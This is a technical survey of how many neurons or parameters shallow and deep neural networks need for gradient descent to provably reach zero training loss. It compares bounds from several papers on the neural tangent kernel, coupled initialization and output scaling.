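The matrix Chernoff bound concerns averages of independent random matrices. If $m$ independent symmetric $n\times n$ matrices have norm at most 1, their average differs from its mean by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2n\,e^{-cm\varepsilon^2}$ for some constant $c$. The kernel at initialization is an average of this kind, with one matrix per neuron. Treating the matrix as a whole pays off when no single direction dominates it. Song and Yang measure this with a number $\alpha$, the furthest that one neuron's matrix can lie from the mean. It can be as large as $n$. A second number $\tau$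 measures how close the inputs are to being perpendicular, through the condition $|x_i\cdot x_j|\le\tau/\sqrt n$ for every pair. Their bounds are then

$$m\gtrsim\frac{n^3\alpha}{\lambda_0^4}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\gtrsim\frac{n^2\alpha(\alpha+\tau^2)}{\lambda_0^4},$$

where $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithms. The second is quadratic in $n$ only if $\alpha$ and $\tau$ stay constant.

That requirement limits the quadratic bound to data sets with at most a constant multiple of $d$ examples. The matrix of inner products between the inputs has trace $n$ and rank at most $d$, so the sum of its squared entries is at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal contributes $n$ to that sum and the other entries contribute at most $n\tau^2$, which gives $n\le(1+\tau^2)d$. Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) also read the general result as $n^4$ in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization*.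 Zhao Song is an author of both papers.

Song and Yang also list two open problems, which they attribute to Yin Tat Lee. The first is whether about $n$ neurons are enough for ReLU, up to logarithms and factors like $\lambda_0$, and the second is whether about $n$ parameters are enough.

### The argument for smooth activations

ReLU's kink forces these proofs to count the neurons that switch. A smooth activation such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, allows a shorter argument about the matrix $J$ of output gradients, known as the Jacobian. The argument uses three numbers:

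- $\mu$, the smallest singular value of $J$ at the start, so that $\mu^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix $K=JJ^\top$
- $\nu$, the largest singular value of $J$ at the start
- $\beta$, a limit on how fast $J$ changes, with $\|J(\theta)-J(\theta')\|\le\beta\|\theta-\theta'\|$ for any two settings of the weights.

(The constant in the PL inequality, which the first section also called $\mu$, is of order $\mu^2$ here.)

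Adding a matrix of norm $s$ to another changes each singular value by at most $s$. Within a distance $\mu/(2\beta)$ of the start, $J$ changes by at most $\mu/2$, so its smallest singular value is at least $\mu/2$ and its largest is at most $\nu+\mu/2\le\frac32\nu$. Because the smallest singular value stays positive, the gradient cannot vanish in this ball unless the loss is zero.

It remains to show that training stays inside. Under gradient flow the weights move at speed $\|J^\top r\|$, where $r$ is the vector of errors, and inside the ball this is at most $\frac32\nu\|r\|$. Meanwhile the error shrinks at the rate

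$$\frac{d\|r\|}{dt}=-\frac{\|J^\top r\|^2}{\|r\|}\le-\frac{\mu^2}{4}\|r\|.$$

Integrating this inequality shows that $\int\|r\|\,dt$ is at most $4\|r(0)\|/\mu^2$. The length of the whole path is therefore at most

$$\frac{3\nu}{2}\cdot\frac{4\|r(0)\|}{\mu^2}=\frac{6\,\nu\,\|r(0)\|}{\mu^2},$$

which is of order $\nu\sqrt{\mathcal L(0)}/\mu^2$. If this is less than the radius $\mu/(2\beta)$, the path can never reach the edge of the ball, and the loss goes to zero. Up to a constant, the condition is

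$$\mathcal L(0)\lesssim\frac{\mu^6}{\beta^2\nu^2}.$$

Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues use this form in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (2021). They also prove it for gradient descent with small enough steps.

A slightly different estimate gives a shorter path. Inside the ball $\|J^\top r\|\ge\frac\mu2\|r\|$, so the error falls by at least $\mu/2$ for every unit of distance travelled. The path is then no longer than $2\|r(0)\|/\mu$, without any $\nu$, and it fits inside the ball if

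$$\|r(0)\|<\frac{\mu^2}{4\beta}.$$

For the toy network $aw$ from the first section, with label 1, the Jacobian is $(w,a)$, so $\mu^2=a^2+w^2$ and $\beta=1$. Starting from $(3,\,0.1)$, the error is $0.7$, which is below $\mu^2/4\approx 2.25$, so the condition holds. The path is at most $0.47$ long, so it stays inside the ball of radius $1.5$ and cannot reach the saddle point at the origin, which is about 3 away. Starting from $(0.1,\,0.1)$, the condition fails because the error is $0.99$ and the limit is $0.005$. Gradient flow still converges to $(1,1)$ from there, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

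### About n² parameters for smooth activations

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, applied the version with the shorter path to a two-layer network. They train only the hidden layer, starting from standard Gaussian weights, and use inputs of length one. The output weights are fixed, half at a positive value and half at its negative. For labels of order one, their magnitude is $1/\sqrt m$ up to a constant, as in the network of Du and colleagues.

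Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and $\|X\|$ its largest singular value. Suppose the first two derivatives of the activation are at most $B$. The three quantities in the condition are then roughly as follows.

| Quantity | Size | Dependence on the width |
|---|---|---|
| smallest singular value μ | √(λ₀/2) | none |
| initial error ‖r(0)‖ | √n | none |
| rate of change β | B‖X‖/√m | falls as 1/√m |

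Here $\lambda_0$ belongs to the kernel of the smooth activation. The last row follows from a classical result of Schur on entrywise products of matrices. Because $\beta$ falls as the network widens, the radius of the ball grows like $\sqrt m$ while the length of the path stays the same. For fixed $B$ the path fits once

$$m\gtrsim\frac{n\,\|X\|^2}{\lambda_0^2}.$$

The factor $\|X\|^2$ measures how strongly the inputs share a common direction. Its largest value is $n$, reached when all the inputs are identical, so the bound is never worse than $n^2/\lambda_0^2$. For random inputs with $n$ larger than $d$, it is about $n/d$, which gives $m\gtrsim n^2/d$ neurons, or $md\gtrsim n^2$ parameters. When $n$ is at most of order $d$, well-spread inputs have $\|X\|$ of order one, and about $n$ neurons are enough.

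Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prefer to state the theorem with a quantity that is easier to compute than $\lambda_0$. They list all products of two coordinates of each input and stack these lists as the rows of a matrix with $d^2$ columns. The square of the matrix's smallest singular value, times a constant that depends on the activation and is positive for softplus, is a lower bound for $\lambda_0$. The matrix can have full row rank only if $n$ is at most of order $d^2$, but using products of more coordinates extends the method to larger data sets. For inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere with $d\le n\le cd^2$, they prove that softplus networks converge when $\sqrt{md}\ge Cn$, where $c$ and $C$ are numerical constants.

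Their convergence rate is better too. Each step multiplies the error by at most $1-c_1d/n$, so the number of steps is of order $(n/d)\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for Du and colleagues. The weights together move a distance of order $\sqrt n$, while their initial norm is about $\sqrt{md}$, which is at least of order $n$.

The analysis also covers stochastic gradient descent with one random example per step. It needs about $n/d$ passes through the data, much like full gradient descent. The guarantee holds only while the random path stays near its starting point, and making the path less likely to leave requires a wider network. Keeping the chance of leaving to at most about $4/N$ requires a number of parameters that grows like $N^2$.

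The text of the paper's first version mistakenly requires the *square* of the number of parameters to exceed the number of examples. The later version corrects this to the square root. The formulas are the same in both.

### Why ReLU needs more neurons

With ReLU, $J$ jumps whenever a neuron switches, so no finite $\beta$ exists. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi instead prove a separate bound on how far the weights can move before $J$ changes too much. The size of this bound can be explained by counting the neurons that switch. The squared norm of the change in $J$ is at most $\|X\|^2$ times the largest fraction of neurons that switch on any one input, so the kernel stays well conditioned as long as that fraction is below a constant times $\lambda_0/\|X\|^2$.

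The cheapest way to switch $s$ neurons on an input $x_i$ is to move those whose value $w_r\cdot x_i$ starts closest to zero. About $s$ of the $m$ neurons start within a distance of order $s/m$, so switching them all takes a combined movement of about $\sqrt s\cdot s/m$. With $s=m\lambda_0/\|X\|^2$, the safe radius is about

$$\sqrt m\left(\frac{\lambda_0}{\|X\|^2}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The path still has a length of about $\sqrt{n/\lambda_0}$, so it fits inside if

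$$m\gtrsim\frac{n\,\|X\|^6}{\lambda_0^4}.$$

For random inputs, this is $n^4/d^3$ neurons, or $n^4/d^2$ parameters. For the least favourable inputs, where $\|X\|^2$ is close to $n$, it is $n^4/\lambda_0^4$, the same as Song and Yang's general bound, although the two proofs handle the kink differently.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also give a ReLU theorem whose width bound does not involve $\lambda_0$. It assumes that every input is at least $\delta$ away from every other input and from its negative. The required width is of order $n^9\|X\|^6/\delta^4$. The power of $n is high because the proof uses a lower bound on $\lambda_0$ of order $\delta/n^2$, and the width grows as $1/\lambda_0^4$. In the later version, they call this lower bound crude and say they believe $\delta/n$ is closer to the truth, which would reduce $n^9$ to $n^5$.

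### Starting from an output of exactly zero

Munteanu and colleagues lowered the ReLU bound for arbitrary inputs to $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ by changing the starting weights. They create the hidden neurons in pairs that share a random weight vector but have opposite output weights, $+1$ and $-1$. The two neurons' contributions cancel, so the network initially outputs zero on every input. Gradient descent then pushes the two neurons in opposite directions, so their contributions stop canceling after the first step. Munteanu and colleagues credit this coupled initialization to Amit Daniely, who used it in 2020 for random inputs.

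The cancellation lets them drop the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the network. Without that factor each neuron's gradient is $\sqrt m$ times as large, but the kernel is $m$ times as large, so the errors decay $m$ times as fast. Each neuron then travels a distance of about

$$\frac{\sqrt n\,\|r(0)\|}{m\lambda_0}\quad\text{instead of}\quad\frac{\sqrt n\,\|r(0)\|}{\sqrt m\,\lambda_0}.$$

With ordinary random weights this gains nothing. The initial output would be of order $\sqrt m$, and $\|r(0)\|$ would grow by the same factor that the network had just saved. With paired neurons $r(0)$ is simply $-y$, whose length is of order $\sqrt n$. Using the limit on movement from Song and Yang, the condition becomes

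$$\frac{n}{m\lambda_0}<\frac{\lambda_0}{n},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>\frac{n^2}{\lambda_0^2}.$$

Bringing the kernel close to its limit at the start and controlling it during training now both take about $n^2/\lambda_0^2$ neurons, so getting a smaller exponent for arbitrary inputs requires improving both steps.

Dropping $1/\sqrt m$ is equivalent to keeping it and multiplying the output by $\sqrt m$. A larger multiplier, with a smaller step size, would shrink the movement further, until the required width depended only on the quality of the starting kernel. The improvement from $n^4$ to $n^2$ therefore comes from keeping the network closer to its initialization. It does not show that a network with ordinary independent weights needs fewer than $n^4$ neurons.

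### Training both layers

In all the theorems so far, the output weights stay fixed. Chaehwan Song (not the Zhao Song of the $n^4$ bound), Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues train both layers, with a smooth activation and independent Gaussian starting weights. Their network has no factor $1/\sqrt m$. The hidden weights start with standard deviation $\omega_1$ and the output weights with $\omega_2$, where $\omega_1\omega_2$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{md}$.

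Training the output layer gives them a convenient lower bound on $\mu$. The gradient with respect to the output weights is the list of hidden activations, so $\mu$ is at least the smallest singular value of the $m\times n$ matrix of activations at the start. Song and colleagues assume well-spread inputs with $n$ about equal to $d^t$ for some whole number $t\ge2$. Apart from logarithms, and with $\omega_1$ held constant, their estimates are

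$$\mu^2\sim m,\quad \nu^2\sim mn,\quad \beta^2\sim\frac nd,\quad \mathcal L(0)\sim\frac nd.$$

Inserting these into $\mathcal L(0)\lesssim\mu^6/(\beta^2\nu^2)$ gives $m^2\gtrsim n^3/d^2$, or

$$m\gtrsim\frac{n^{3/2}}{d}.$$

That is $n^{3/2}$ parameters. The number of neurons never falls below $n$, because $n\approx d^t$ with $t\ge2$ means $d$ is at most about $\sqrt n$. At $d=\sqrt n$ the bound is of order $n$.

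This exponent depends on the assumption that the labels have total squared size at most 1, whereas for $n$ labels of order one the total is about $n$. For such labels, the same estimates give $\mathcal L(0)\sim n$, and the required width grows by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the matrix of output weights stays bounded throughout training. The authors suggest enforcing this with an extra projection step.

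The appendix to *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* drops this last assumption. The output weights cannot move further than the length of the path, about $\nu\sqrt{\mathcal L(0)}/\mu^2\sim n/\sqrt{md}$. Replacing the assumed constant in $\beta$ with this limit multiplies the requirement on $m^2$ by $n^2/(md)$, so the condition becomes $m^3\gtrsim n^5/d^3$, or $n^{5/3}$ parameters. The starting output weights must also be small, which favours the near-initialization regime.

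Tsipory and colleagues give this result as a width of $n^{5/3}$ under standard initialization in their main text, but as $md=\Omega(n^{5/3})$ in a footnote. The footnote matches the derivation, so $n^{5/3}$ is a number of parameters, not a width. However, the main text may be closer to what standard initialization requires. Song and colleagues treat $\omega_1$ as a constant in their condition, but LeCun's scheme sets it to $1/\sqrt d$. The condition contains a negative power of $\omega_1$, so for inputs of length one the required number of parameters grows by at least a factor of $d$. The network then needs at least $n^{5/3}$ neurons where the condition gave $n^{5/3}$ parameters, and at least $n^{3/2}$ neurons where it gave $n^{3/2}$ parameters.

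The exponent $3/2$ is also partly due to using the longer of the two path estimates. Here $\nu/\mu$ is about $\sqrt n$, so the estimate with $\nu$ is too long by that factor. If we use the shorter estimate and change nothing else, the path fits inside the ball once $m$ exceeds about $n/d$, and the output weights stay bounded without our having to assume it. Then $\mu$ limits the width, because an $m\times n$ matrix with $m<n$ maps some nonzero vector to zero, which makes the relevant smallest singular value zero. By this count, a width of about $n$ should be enough for smooth activations when $\omega_1$ is constant.

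Song and colleagues also hoped to escape the near-initialization regime by making $\omega_2$ large relative to $\omega_1$. Their upper bound on the gap between the network and its linearization grows without limit as $\omega_2/\omega_1$ increases. But a large upper bound doesn't mean the gap is large, and they say a proof would need a lower bound.

### The two-layer bounds compared

Published comparisons of these results can be misleading. The table in Song and colleagues' paper is labeled as a count of parameters, but the $n^6$ it lists for Du and colleagues is a number of neurons. The table also omits the conditions on the data that Song and Yang's $n^2$ bound requires. It lists Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's $n^2$ as a ReLU result, but that bound holds for smooth activations, and their ReLU theorem needs $n^4/d^2$ parameters. A more recent theorem by Tsipory and colleagues, for two-layer networks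 with noisy training, still needs about $n^2$ neurons, so it does not lower the exponent.

The table below omits constant and logarithmic factors. Bounds with $d$ in the denominator assume well-spread inputs, for which $\lambda_0$ is roughly constant. The last column uses $n=10{,}000$ such inputs in $d=100$ dimensions, with $\lambda_0=1$.

| Result | Activation | Layers trained | Initialization | Neurons | Parameters | Neurons in the example |
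|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | hidden | independent Gaussian, output signs ±1 | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | n⁶d/λ₀⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang, any inputs | ReLU | hidden | same | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | n⁴d/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Song and Yang, nearly perpendicular inputs | ReLU | hidden | same | n²/λ₀⁴ | n²d/λ₀⁴ | not applicable, n is too large |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | hidden | independent Gaussian, half the output weights negative | n⁴/d³ | n⁴/d² | 10¹⁰ |
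| Munteanu and colleagues | ReLU | hidden | Gaussian pairs that cancel | n²/λ₀² | n²d/λ₀² | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth | hidden | independent Gaussian, half the output weights negative | n²/d | n² | 10⁶ |
| Song and colleagues, output weights not assumed bounded | smooth | both | independent Gaussian, small output weights | n^(5/3)/d | n^(5/3) | 46,000 |
| Song and colleagues, output weights assumed bounded | smooth | both | independent Gaussian | n^(3/2)/d | n^(3/2) | 10⁴ |

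## When is a width of about n log n enough?

At the start of training, about $n\log n$ neurons are enough to make the tangent kernel matrix well conditioned, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue is safely above zero. Most of the extra powers of $n$ in the previous section come from keeping the matrix well conditioned as the weights move. A few theorems cover the whole of training with about $n$ neurons, or even $n/d$, but they require some frozen layers, unusual initial weights, or an enlarged output, or they guarantee something weaker than zero loss on arbitrary labels.

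### The kernel at the start

*Neural Tangent Kernel at Initialization* (Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general result for smooth activations. It covers networks with a fixed number of hidden layers, all of width $m$. The only assumptions about the inputs are that they all have the same length and that $\lambda_1$ is positive. Here $\lambda_1$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the $n$-by-$n$ matrix with entries $\mathbb E[\sigma(w\cdot x_i)\,\sigma(w\cdot x_j)]$, where $w$ is the random weight vector of a first-layer neuron. It plays the same role as $\lambda_0$, but its matrix compares the outputs of neurons instead of their gradients. If $m$ is at least a constant times $n\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$, then the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is at least a constant times $\lambda_1$, except with probability $\delta$ plus a term of order $1/m$.

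The proof throws away most of the kernel. The gradient of the network's output with respect to the output weights is just the list of outputs of the last hidden layer. Write $a_r$ for the $n$ outputs of neuron $r$ in that layer, one per training example. With a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the network, the output weights contribute $\frac1m\sum_r a_ra_r^\top$ to $K$. The contributions of the other layers have no negative eigenvalues, so

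$$\lambda_{\min}(K)\ \ge\ \lambda_{\min}\Big(\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m a_r a_r^\top\Big).$$

The starting output weights do not appear on the right, so the bound holds for any choice of them.

Given the earlier layers, the vectors $a_r$ are independent, and the right-hand side involves an average of $m$ independent matrices. Such an average can fall well short of its mean if rare neurons with huge outputs account for much of the mean, so the size of a single term matters. Each $a_r$ has $n$ entries of order one, so $\|a_r\|^2$ is typically about $n$. A lemma in the supplement to *Neural Tangent Kernel at Initialization* implies that it rarely exceeds $n\log n$ by more than a constant factor.

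Now suppose that independent matrices have no negative eigenvalues and norm at most $R$, and that the smallest eigenvalue of their mean is $\lambda$. By one version of the matrix Chernoff bound, the smallest eigenvalue of their average drops below $\lambda/2$ with probability at most $n\,e^{-cm\lambda/R}$. Setting $R=n\log n$ and asking for a probability of at most $\delta$ gives

$$m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{n\log n}{\lambda}\,\log\frac n\delta .$$

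The full proof produces one more logarithm than the theorem states. The two-sided inequality from the previous section would give about $n^2$ neurons here, because the width would depend on $(R/\lambda)^2$. A one-sided bound requires fewer neurons because adding a matrix without negative eigenvalues never lowers the smallest eigenvalue.

In a deeper network, $\lambda$ belongs to the last hidden layer, so Banerjee and colleagues also have to show that it does not shrink to nearly zero between the first layer, where its value is $\lambda_1$, and the last. They do this by expanding the activation in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution. For ReLU, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar had already obtained about the same width, but only for random inputs.

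Tsipory and colleagues sharpened the result because their proof for noisy training requires bad initializations to be extremely rare. They require $m\gtrsim\frac{n}{\lambda_1}\log\frac{n}{\lambda_1}\log n$, and their failure probability falls exponentially in $m$. Doubling the width roughly squares this probability, whereas it would only halve a term of order $1/m$.

This version also makes explicit the factor $1/\lambda_1$, which can be large. If two inputs of length one are a small distance $s$ apart and the activation is no steeper than 1, as Banerjee and colleagues assume, a neuron's outputs on them differ by at most $|w\cdot(x-x')|$, so $\lambda_1$ is at most of order $s^2$. Among $n$ random points on a sphere in three dimensions, the closest pair is about $1/n$ apart, so $\lambda_1$ is at most about $1/n^2$ and the "linear" width $n/\lambda_1$ is at least about $n^3$. The width is close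 to linear when $\lambda_1$ stays roughly constant, for example for random inputs whose number grows no faster than a fixed power of $d$.

Banerjee and colleagues tested a favourable case, using Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions and networks with two hidden layers. They set the width equal to the number of examples, which they varied from 200 to 4000. As the number of examples grew, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel fell slightly and then levelled off, staying roughly between 0.012 and 0.016 for the sigmoid activation and between 0.06 and 0.07 for tanh.

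Even fewer neurons are enough for such data if the kernel includes the hidden layers' contribution. Montanari and Zhong computed the kernel of two-layer ReLU networks for random inputs in $d = 20$ dimensions, with only the hidden layer trainable. The kernel abruptly stopped being singular once the number of parameters exceeded the number of examples, which happens at a width of about $n/d$.

### Freezing the hidden layers

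The simplest way to preserve a good kernel is to train only the output weights. The vectors $a_r$ then never change and the predictions are linear in the output weights, so training with the squared loss is ordinary least squares. A width of $n\log n$ is enough throughout training, and the loss falls exponentially, but the hidden layers keep their random initial weights.

According to *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, the guarantee in Kawaguchi and Huang's *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) covers gradient descent on the last layer only. The 2019 abstract makes a broader claim, that gradient descent finds a global minimum of the non-convex problem "of all layers" for networks whose number of parameters is only linear in $n$.

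Kawaguchi and Huang's definition of trainability allows a separate learning rate for every parameter, and their proof sets the rate to zero for every weight outside the output layer, so only the output layer is trained. The abstract is still true in one sense, since the loss approaches the lowest value that any setting of all the layers could give.

The network is unusual in that its last hidden layer has about $n$ neurons but the one before it has only about $\log n$, so the matrix between them has about $n\log n$ weights instead of $n^2$. The earlier layers are also narrow, so the total number of parameters is nearly linear in $n$ even though one layer has about as many neurons as there are training examples. The result holds for any convex loss whose gradient does not change too abruptly, including cross-entropy, but the activation has to be very smooth and level off for very negative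 inputs, like softplus or the sigmoid.

Kawaguchi and Huang prove without concentration inequalities that the last hidden layer can fit any labels. The determinant of $\sum_r a_ra_r^\top$ is an analytic function of the weights. They exhibit one setting of the weights where it is not zero, and an analytic function that is not identically zero vanishes only on a set of probability zero. So $n$ neurons are enough, with no logarithmic factor, but the smallest eigenvalue, though positive, may be tiny.

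The smaller width comes with a weaker guarantee on running time. Gradient descent provably gets within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loss after a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon$, so making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps. The number of steps also grows with the squared distance from the starting output weights to the nearest weights that fit the data perfectly. This distance can be very large when the kernel is nearly singular. The proof also assumes that the inputs are at least some fixed distance apart, and the constants in the bounds depend on that separation.

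### Training every layer with a last hidden layer of width n

In Nguyen's analysis, gradient descent trains every layer. The proof still relies on the output weights' contribution to the kernel, but the last hidden layer's outputs now change during training, and the theorem gives conditions under which they do not change too much.

Let $A$ be the $n$-by-$m$ matrix of those outputs, with one row per example, and let $\alpha_0$ be its smallest singular value at the start. This requires $m\ge n$. (There is no factor $1/\sqrt m$ in this network, so $\alpha_0$ grows like $\sqrt m$ under standard initialization.) For each layer $l$, pick an allowance $C_l$ for how much the norm of $W_l$ may grow, and write $b_l=\|W_l\|+C_l$ for the resulting ceiling. Let $P_l$ be the product of the ceilings of all the hidden layers except layer $l$. Let $\|X\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of all squared input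 coordinates, and $r(0)$ the vector of initial errors. The theorem for ReLU networks of any depth assumes

$$\alpha_0^2\ \ge\ 16\,\|X\|_F\,\|r(0)\|\,\max_l\frac{1}{C_l}\prod_{p\ne l}b_p,$$

$$\alpha_0^3\ \ge\ 32\,\|X\|_F^2\,\|r(0)\|\;b_L\sum_{l<L}P_l^2,$$

$$\alpha_0^2\ \ge\ 16\,\|X\|_F^2\;b_L^2\sum_{l<L}P_l^2 .$$

For a small enough step size $\eta$, each step then multiplies the loss by at most $1-\eta\alpha_0^2/8$.

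The proof is by induction over the steps. Suppose that so far every layer has stayed below its ceiling, the smallest singular value of $A$ has stayed above $\alpha_0/2$, and the loss has shrunk at the stated rate. The gradient for each layer is at most the size of the error times $\|X\|_F$ times the norms of the other layers. Since the errors shrink geometrically, the total movement of layer $l$ is finite, and the first inequality keeps it below $C_l$. Together with the second inequality, this limits how much $A$ can change, so its smallest singular value falls by at most half.

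To bound the loss, Nguyen splits each step into two parts. The first changes the output weights while $A$ stays fixed. This is a least-squares step, and it lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\alpha_0^2$. The second changes the hidden weights, which might raise the loss again, but the third inequality limits the increase to half of that decrease.

This argument doesn't require counting the neurons that switch on or off, because the matrix $A$ contains the outputs of ReLU rather than its derivative, and the output of ReLU never changes by more than its input does. Proofs that leave the output layer fixed do require this count, because every term in their kernel contains the derivative.

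Now for a start that satisfies all three inequalities with $m=n$. Set the output weights to zero and multiply the hidden weights by a large number $\beta$. In the two-layer case, with both allowances equal to 1, the initial error is just $-y$, and the first inequality becomes

$$\beta^2\alpha_0^2\ \ge\ 16\,\|X\|_F\,\|y\|\,(\beta\|W_1\|+1).$$

The left side grows like $\beta^2$ and the right side only like $\beta$, so the inequality holds for large enough $\beta$, provided $\alpha_0$ was positive before the scaling. The other two inequalities also hold for large $\beta$, and the same comparison of powers works at any depth.

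Although gradient descent trains every layer, this initialization again makes training very close to least squares on the output weights. When the hidden outputs are $\beta$ times as large, the output weights need to reach a size of only about $1/\beta$ to fit the labels. The gradient for the hidden weights is proportional to these small output weights, and the errors disappear in a time of order $1/\beta^2$, so the hidden weights move by roughly $1/\beta^3$, while their own size is of order $\beta$.

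### Why standard initialization costs more

Under LeCun's scheme, $\beta$ cannot be chosen freely. For a two-layer network with inputs of length $\sqrt d$ and well-spread data, $\alpha_0$ is about $\sqrt m$, $\|W_1\|$ is about $\sqrt{m/d}$, $\|W_2\|$ is of order one, $\|X\|_F=\sqrt{nd}$, and $\|r(0)\|$ is about $\sqrt n$. Substituting these sizes into the theorem, again with allowances of 1, gives a separate width requirement for each quantity the proof must control.

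| What the proof has to control | Width it takes |
|---|---|
| growth of the hidden weights | n√d |
| growth of the output weights | n² |
| change in the hidden layer's outputs | n·d^(2/3) |
| damage to the loss from moving hidden weights | nd |

When $d$ is at most $n$, the largest entry is $n^2$, which is the width Nguyen states. (For $d$ larger than $n$, the entry in the last row would be the largest.) So the quadratic width comes from requiring the output weights to grow by at most 1, not from the hidden layer.

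The result in that row looks improvable. Nguyen bounds the speed of the output weights by its largest possible value, as if the errors always pointed in the direction that $A$ stretches most. The shorter path estimate from the previous section avoids this by showing that, under gradient flow, all the weights together travel at most $2\|r(0)\|/\alpha_0$, or about $\sqrt{n/m}$. The matrix $A$ changes by at most that distance times the largest singular value of the inputs, which is about $\sqrt n$ for well-spread inputs with $d\le n$. The change is therefore about $n/\sqrt m$, which stays below half of $\alpha_0\approx\sqrt m$ once $m$ exceeds a constant times $n$.

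This calculation requires no limit on the output weights. Gradient flow does not need the table's last row either, because the hidden layer's contribution to the kernel has no negative eigenvalues and so cannot raise the loss. By this count, a two-layer ReLU network with LeCun's initialization, well-spread inputs and both layers trained needs about $n$ neurons, up to logarithmic factors. Nguyen does not draw this conclusion, and a theorem would still have to deal with finite steps, but the calculation suggests that the square comes from the estimate rather than from the training.

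Deeper networks face a different obstacle. A change in an early layer reaches the last hidden layer through the weight matrix that feeds it, whose norm grows like $\sqrt m$ when only the last hidden layer is wide. Both sides of the third inequality then grow in proportion to $m$, so widening the last hidden layer doesn't help satisfy it. Nguyen avoids this by giving the output weights a variance of $m^{-4/3}$ instead of the $m^{-1}$ in LeCun's scheme. The right side then grows only like $m^{2/3}$, so the inequality holds once $m^{1/3}$ exceeds about $\|X\|_F^2$, which leads to the cubic width.

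The full condition is $m\gtrsim n^3\max(d,m')^3$, where $m'$ is the width of the other hidden layers. People usually quote it as $n^3$, which is reasonable only if $d$ and $m'$ are tiny compared with $n$. With $n=10{,}000$ and $d=m'=100$, the full condition requires $10^{18}$ neurons, a million times more than $n^3$.

### Enlarging the output

If you multiply a network's output by a factor $\kappa$, each weight has to move less to produce the same change in the predictions. In the condition $\|r(0)\|<\mu^2/(4\beta)$ from the previous section, $\mu$ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian and $\beta$ limits how fast the Jacobian changes. Both grow by the factor $\kappa$, so the right side grows by $\kappa$ as well. With paired neurons that cancel at the start, the initial error stays at $\|y\|$ regardless of $\kappa$. Any network with a smooth activation and a nonsingular starting kernel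 therefore converges if $\kappa$ is large enough.

For a two-layer network with only the hidden layer trained, inserting the sizes from the previous section for random inputs with $n\ge d$ gives

$$\sqrt n\ \lesssim\ \kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{md}{n}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \kappa\ \gtrsim\ \frac{n}{\sqrt{md}} .$$

Montanari and Zhong state a theorem of exactly this form, which they adapted from earlier work. It requires a number of parameters $md$ above $n$ by logarithmic factors, so about $n/d$ neurons, together with $\kappa\ge Cn/\sqrt{md}$. Gradient flow then brings the squared loss to zero exponentially fast, for labels that can be anything of ordinary size. The inputs have to be uniformly random on a sphere, with $n$ between $d$ and a fixed power of $d$. The activation needs a bounded second derivative, which rules out ReLU. (Because of the pairing the initial output is exactly zero, so here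 $\kappa$ is the size that the output would have had with independent neurons.)

Width and scale can replace each other in this condition. With $n=10{,}000$ and $d=100$, and leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Neurons | Parameters | Output scale κ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁴ | 100 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁸ | 1 |

The last row gives Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's width of $n^2/d$ neurons. Going up the table, the network is less and less free to depart from its linearization, but the methods for controlling an ordinary network don't improve.

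That loss of freedom limits what the network learns. Montanari and Zhong show that once $\kappa$ is well above the minimum, the trained network's predictions on new inputs nearly match those of a linear model that uses the network's gradients at initialization as fixed features. For random inputs on a sphere, they show that such a model fits every training label but learns only the linear part of the underlying pattern when $n$ is well between $d$ and $d^2$, and only the part of degree two or less when $n$ is well between $d^2$ and $d^3$.

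When $\kappa$ is of order one, their comparison with the linear model requires more than $n^2$ parameters. They call that condition "likely to be a proof artifact" and expect later work to improve it. For now, their detailed results between $n$ and $n^2$ parameters apply to the linear model, and to a network only if its output is scaled up.

A large scale also has practical drawbacks. The kernel grows by a factor of $\kappa^2$, so gradient descent must take steps that are smaller by the same factor, and the faster convergence of gradient flow does not reduce the number of steps. When training is noisy, a large scale can also increase the required width rather than reduce it. Tsipory and colleagues need a width proportional to $\kappa^2$ when $\kappa$ exceeds 1, unless they add more noise.

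The required scale also depends on how long training lasts. *The NTK approximation is valid for longer than you think* (Boix-Adserà, 2023) shows that, for models trained with the squared loss in a general lazy-training setting, a scale of order $T$ keeps the linear approximation valid up to training time $T$. The earlier bound required a scale of order $T^2$, and the new bound is tight. Montanari and Zhong can use one fixed scale for unlimited time because they know that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive. The errors therefore decay exponentially, and the weights stop moving before the linear approximation fails.

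### Asking only for the right class

All of these theorems require the network to fit $n$ numerical targets. In binary classification, it only has to get $n$ signs right, which is much less demanding. Daniely (2019), in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization*, proved that a two-layer network trained with stochastic gradient descent can memorize $n$ randomly labelled points on a sphere with about $n/d$ hidden neurons, and so about $n$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

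This is close to the smallest size one could hope for, but the 2019 result doesn't guarantee that the network memorizes every example. According to Montanari and Zhong, it covers all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them and needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$ parameters. Getting 99% of the examples right could then take $10{,}000n$ parameters, ignoring constant factors. A later paper by Daniely covers every example when the inputs are Gaussian, with about $n(\log d)^4$ parameters.

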